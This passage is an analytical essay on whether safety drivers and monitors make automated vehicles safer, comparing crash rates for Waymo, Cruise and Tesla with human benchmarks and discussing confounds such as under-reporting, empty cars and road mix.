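| Waymo, driverless | 1.0 million | 14 | 14.1 | 8–24 |
| Cruise, driverless | 0.73 million | 44 | 60.5 | 44–81 |

Waymo's driverless cars crashed slightly less often than the supervised cars, but that rate is based on 14 crashes, so the true rate could easily have been 50% higher. Cruise's driverless cars crashed almost four times as often as the supervised group. Cruise's safety drivers may have been preventing many crashes before they were taken out of the cars, or its software may have been worse than that of Waymo, Lyft and Zoox, whose cars are also in the supervised group. The published rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

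Uber cars ran all day, while the driverless cars drove more at night, when there was less traffic. Uber drivers may also have left some minor crashes unreported.

In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, the safety driver had taken over just before the collision. Chen and Shladover counted these against the software, which is reasonable if the driver was trying to escape a danger the software had created. But the takeover itself may have caused some of them. To find out, somebody would have to replay each crash, as Waymo did with its own interventions.

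Chen and Shladover also mention a study by Song and colleagues in which 68% of takeovers prevented an imminent collision. Waymo's figure is less than 0.1%. The two differ so much because Song's team studied the events leading up to crashes, so it missed the thousands of takeovers after which nothing happened.

### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

The records of driverless taxis are now much larger, but they don't show what adding a safety driver would change. They provide a comparison between Waymo's software, with remote assistants available, and ordinary people driving ordinary cars.

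Waymo publishes its own regularly updated comparison. The figures below cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. The ranges are again calculated from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the human rates are exact.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 82–99% |
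| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77–86% |

The first range is wide because Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. Waymo's September update extended the record to 270 million miles and gave almost the same results, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

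Waymo calculates human crash rates from police reports and mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Their largest study using it covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than for human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

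The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's driverless cars in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports that they found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and allowing for chance variation alone, the range for the reduction is 60% to 76%.

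The researchers had to read the crash reports one by one because companies must report minor contacts that most motorists would never mention to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of the 736 public-road crashes from all companies.

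That judgement could be wrong in many individual cases without changing the conclusion. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model sort the federal reports by a similar rule, and the model kept about a quarter more of them. If Waymo's rate rose by that much, it would still be about 61% below the human rate.

IIHS's results vary by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's table shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be correct, because IIHS counted every crash that a person would report and Waymo counted only those that injured someone. The taxis apparently have more trouble avoiding minor bumps in San Francisco than serious crashes.

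Of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened under supervision. Waymo gave IIHS no mileage for its supervised cars, so IIHS couldn't calculate the crash rate needed for a comparison.

The driverless taxis had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, so even a perfect safety driver could prevent no more than that. In nearly half of these crashes, one vehicle rear-ended another. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely rear-end others, so the taxi was probably the one in front in most cases, where a safety driver can seldom help. If safety drivers took over once every 225 miles, as they did in 2019, and caused an injury crash in one of every 6,200 takeovers, they would cause about as many injury crashes as even a perfect safety driver could prevent.

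### How the benchmark changes the answer

How Cruise's crash record compares with that of human drivers depends heavily on which drivers are chosen. Cruise announced that its cars, during their first million miles, had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, but Chen and Shladover found that its driverless cars crashed about four times as often as Uber's human drivers.

Much of the gap comes from different estimates of the human crash rate. Cruise used a study that put it at one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. Chen and Shladover suspect that this study counted some crashes twice, while their own figure of 15.5 may be too low because Uber drivers don't report every crash. The Cruise rate they calculated would look about average compared with the higher figure.

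Under-reporting also affects Waymo's figures. About a third of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without this adjustment, its taxis would still have about 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Empty cars also affect the injury comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. Half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 44% of those with passengers injured someone, compared with 14% of those without. If every taxi had been occupied, Waymo's injury rate might have been about 1.1 per million miles. That would still be 72% below its human benchmark, or 58% below without the adjustment for unreported crashes.

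This confound would be worse in a study of supervision. A supervised car always has someone inside who can get hurt, so its crashes could injure more people than a driverless car's even if both crashed equally often.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Swiss Re and Waymo checked whether this explained Waymo's results over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. So drivers of those newer cars had about 20% fewer claims than drivers in general, and the age of the cars accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

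The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the period that IIHS studied, and that human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes there. The results therefore don't measure the safety of the freeway trips that Waymo began later and has since suspended.

Searching crash reports by operator type can mislead because companies label their driverless cars differently. Waymo marks its cars as having no operator, while Cruise marked its own as having a remote one. Jang found that a search for "no operator" between 2021 and 2024 returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, which someone might mistake for the record of the whole industry.

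### Counting crashes without counting miles

Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 automated vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo also runs by far the largest fleet in the state, so this share alone doesn't show that its vehicles are less safe than others.

Suppose Waymo had driven 90 million miles in California by then, and all the other companies together 3 million. Waymo, with 94% of the crashes, would have had 6 crashes per million miles, half the others' rate of 12. This example uses invented mileages to illustrate that a crash count depends on how much a company drives as well as how safely.

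The count also mixes serious crashes with trivial ones. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reports to federal regulators changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Nor does the count separate crashes the taxi caused from those another driver caused, such as by hitting a taxi stopped at a red light.

Raw counts can't show whether cars with supervisors are safer than those without. They are still useful for finding new kinds of failure, such as driving into closed freeway lanes, which regulators can act on without a crash rate.

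### Drivers supervising their own cars

The evidence that driver assistance prevents crashes is weak, even though millions of people use it. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined police reports and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with and without it. They found no convincing evidence that driver assistance prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking.

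This result reflects how a person and a machine drive together more than it reflects supervision alone. The machine might prevent some crashes while its inattentive driver fails to prevent others. As with automatic emergency braking, the studies' data also didn't always show whether the feature was on.

Abdel-Aty and Ding, whose study Jang summarises, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most matched situations, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash. However, they were about five times as likely to crash at dawn and dusk, and about twice as likely when turning. The study grouped driverless cars, test cars and private cars with driver assistance together, which limits what it can show about supervision.

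Tesla claims that its supervised driving feature has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. But people often use it on easy highway journeys, and an example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that everyone has one crash per million miles on highways and three in cities, whether or not the feature is on. If people do 70% of their normal driving in cities but only 42% of their driving with the feature, their crash rates will be

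- without the feature, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4
- with the feature, 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 3 = 1.84

The feature appears to prevent 23% of crashes although it prevents none.

The 42% is the real city share in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36% a year earlier, according to Motorhead. The newsletter also counted crashes in which airbags deployed in Teslas with driver assistance. Between January and September, it counted 414 off the highway, almost three times as many as a year before, and 536 on highways, up 160%. It concludes that crashes are growing faster than mileage and that the feature is becoming less safe.

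Some of that decline may come from where people use it. In the example above, raising the city share from 36% to 42% increases the crash rate by 7% with no change in the software or the drivers. City driving can't explain the rise on highways, though. Explaining that rise would require Tesla to publish miles and crashes for each type of road, along with how often the driver took over just before impact.

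### Tesla's taxis with and without monitors

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* repeats Electrek's estimate that the cars had covered about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* gives almost the same rate from an earlier count of nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles.

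Both articles conclude that the taxis crash far more often than human drivers. Dagens estimates four times as often, using Tesla's own figure of one minor crash every 229,000 miles for the average American driver. Jacobs compares the taxis with police-reported crashes, which happen about once every 500,000 miles nationally. In both comparisons, the taxi figures come from reports the company is required to file, while the human figures leave out many minor collisions.

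A fairer estimate would count only the crashes that a motorist would have reported, but we can only guess how many of the 14 qualify. If the share were 22%, as IIHS found for other companies, there would be about three, or one every 260,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's four cities had one every 246,000 miles. But regulators raised the damage threshold for company reports in 2025, so Tesla's share is probably higher than 22%. Its crash rate could be anywhere from about the human average to several times higher.

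Tesla's crash rate isn't clearly worse than Waymo's either. Dagens gives Waymo one crash every 98,000 miles. Tesla had only 14 crashes, so by chance alone its true rate could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

For most of this period, Tesla redacted the descriptions in its crash reports, so outsiders couldn't read what had happened. It first reported only property damage from a crash in July 2025, then amended the report five months later to add that somebody had needed hospital treatment. According to Engadget, the unredacted reports later showed that two cars had clipped other vehicles' mirrors and one had hit a dog.

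A monitor in the passenger seat can do little to stop the car from clipping another vehicle's mirror. The monitor can't steer, and at city speeds the car may be a few tenths of a second from hitting it when the mistake becomes obvious. These crashes are therefore weak evidence about safety drivers, who can steer and brake.

Tesla began running taxis without monitors in January 2026. By July it claimed more than 380,000 miles without them and "zero notable incidents", a phrase from its earnings call quoted in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Waymo's benchmark for average human drivers in Austin is 3.35 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have a better than one-in-four chance of driving the same distance without an injury crash, so Tesla didn't need exceptional software to achieve its record.

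Tesla's later figure of 3.1 million miles without monitors and with no injuries is stronger evidence, since human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance. But the figure comes from the company itself and covers only injuries. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service, though nobody has published the number of miles driven in that period.

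Tesla's taxis had two crashes with minor injuries in about 800,000 miles with monitors on board, if CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* and Electrek's mileage estimate are right. Tesla claims they had no such crashes in 3.1 million miles without monitors. Better software, rather than the monitors' absence, could explain the lower rate, because Tesla kept monitors in the cars while it was least sure of the software and had months to improve it before and after they left.

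Almost every comparison of supervised and unsupervised vehicles has the same problem, because companies put people in the cars they trust least, on the roads they find hardest. Waymo's specialists, for example, now supervise freeway driving because its taxis kept entering closed lanes there. Even if these supervised test cars crash more often than the driverless taxis on city streets, the specialists may still be preventing most of the crashes that would happen without them.
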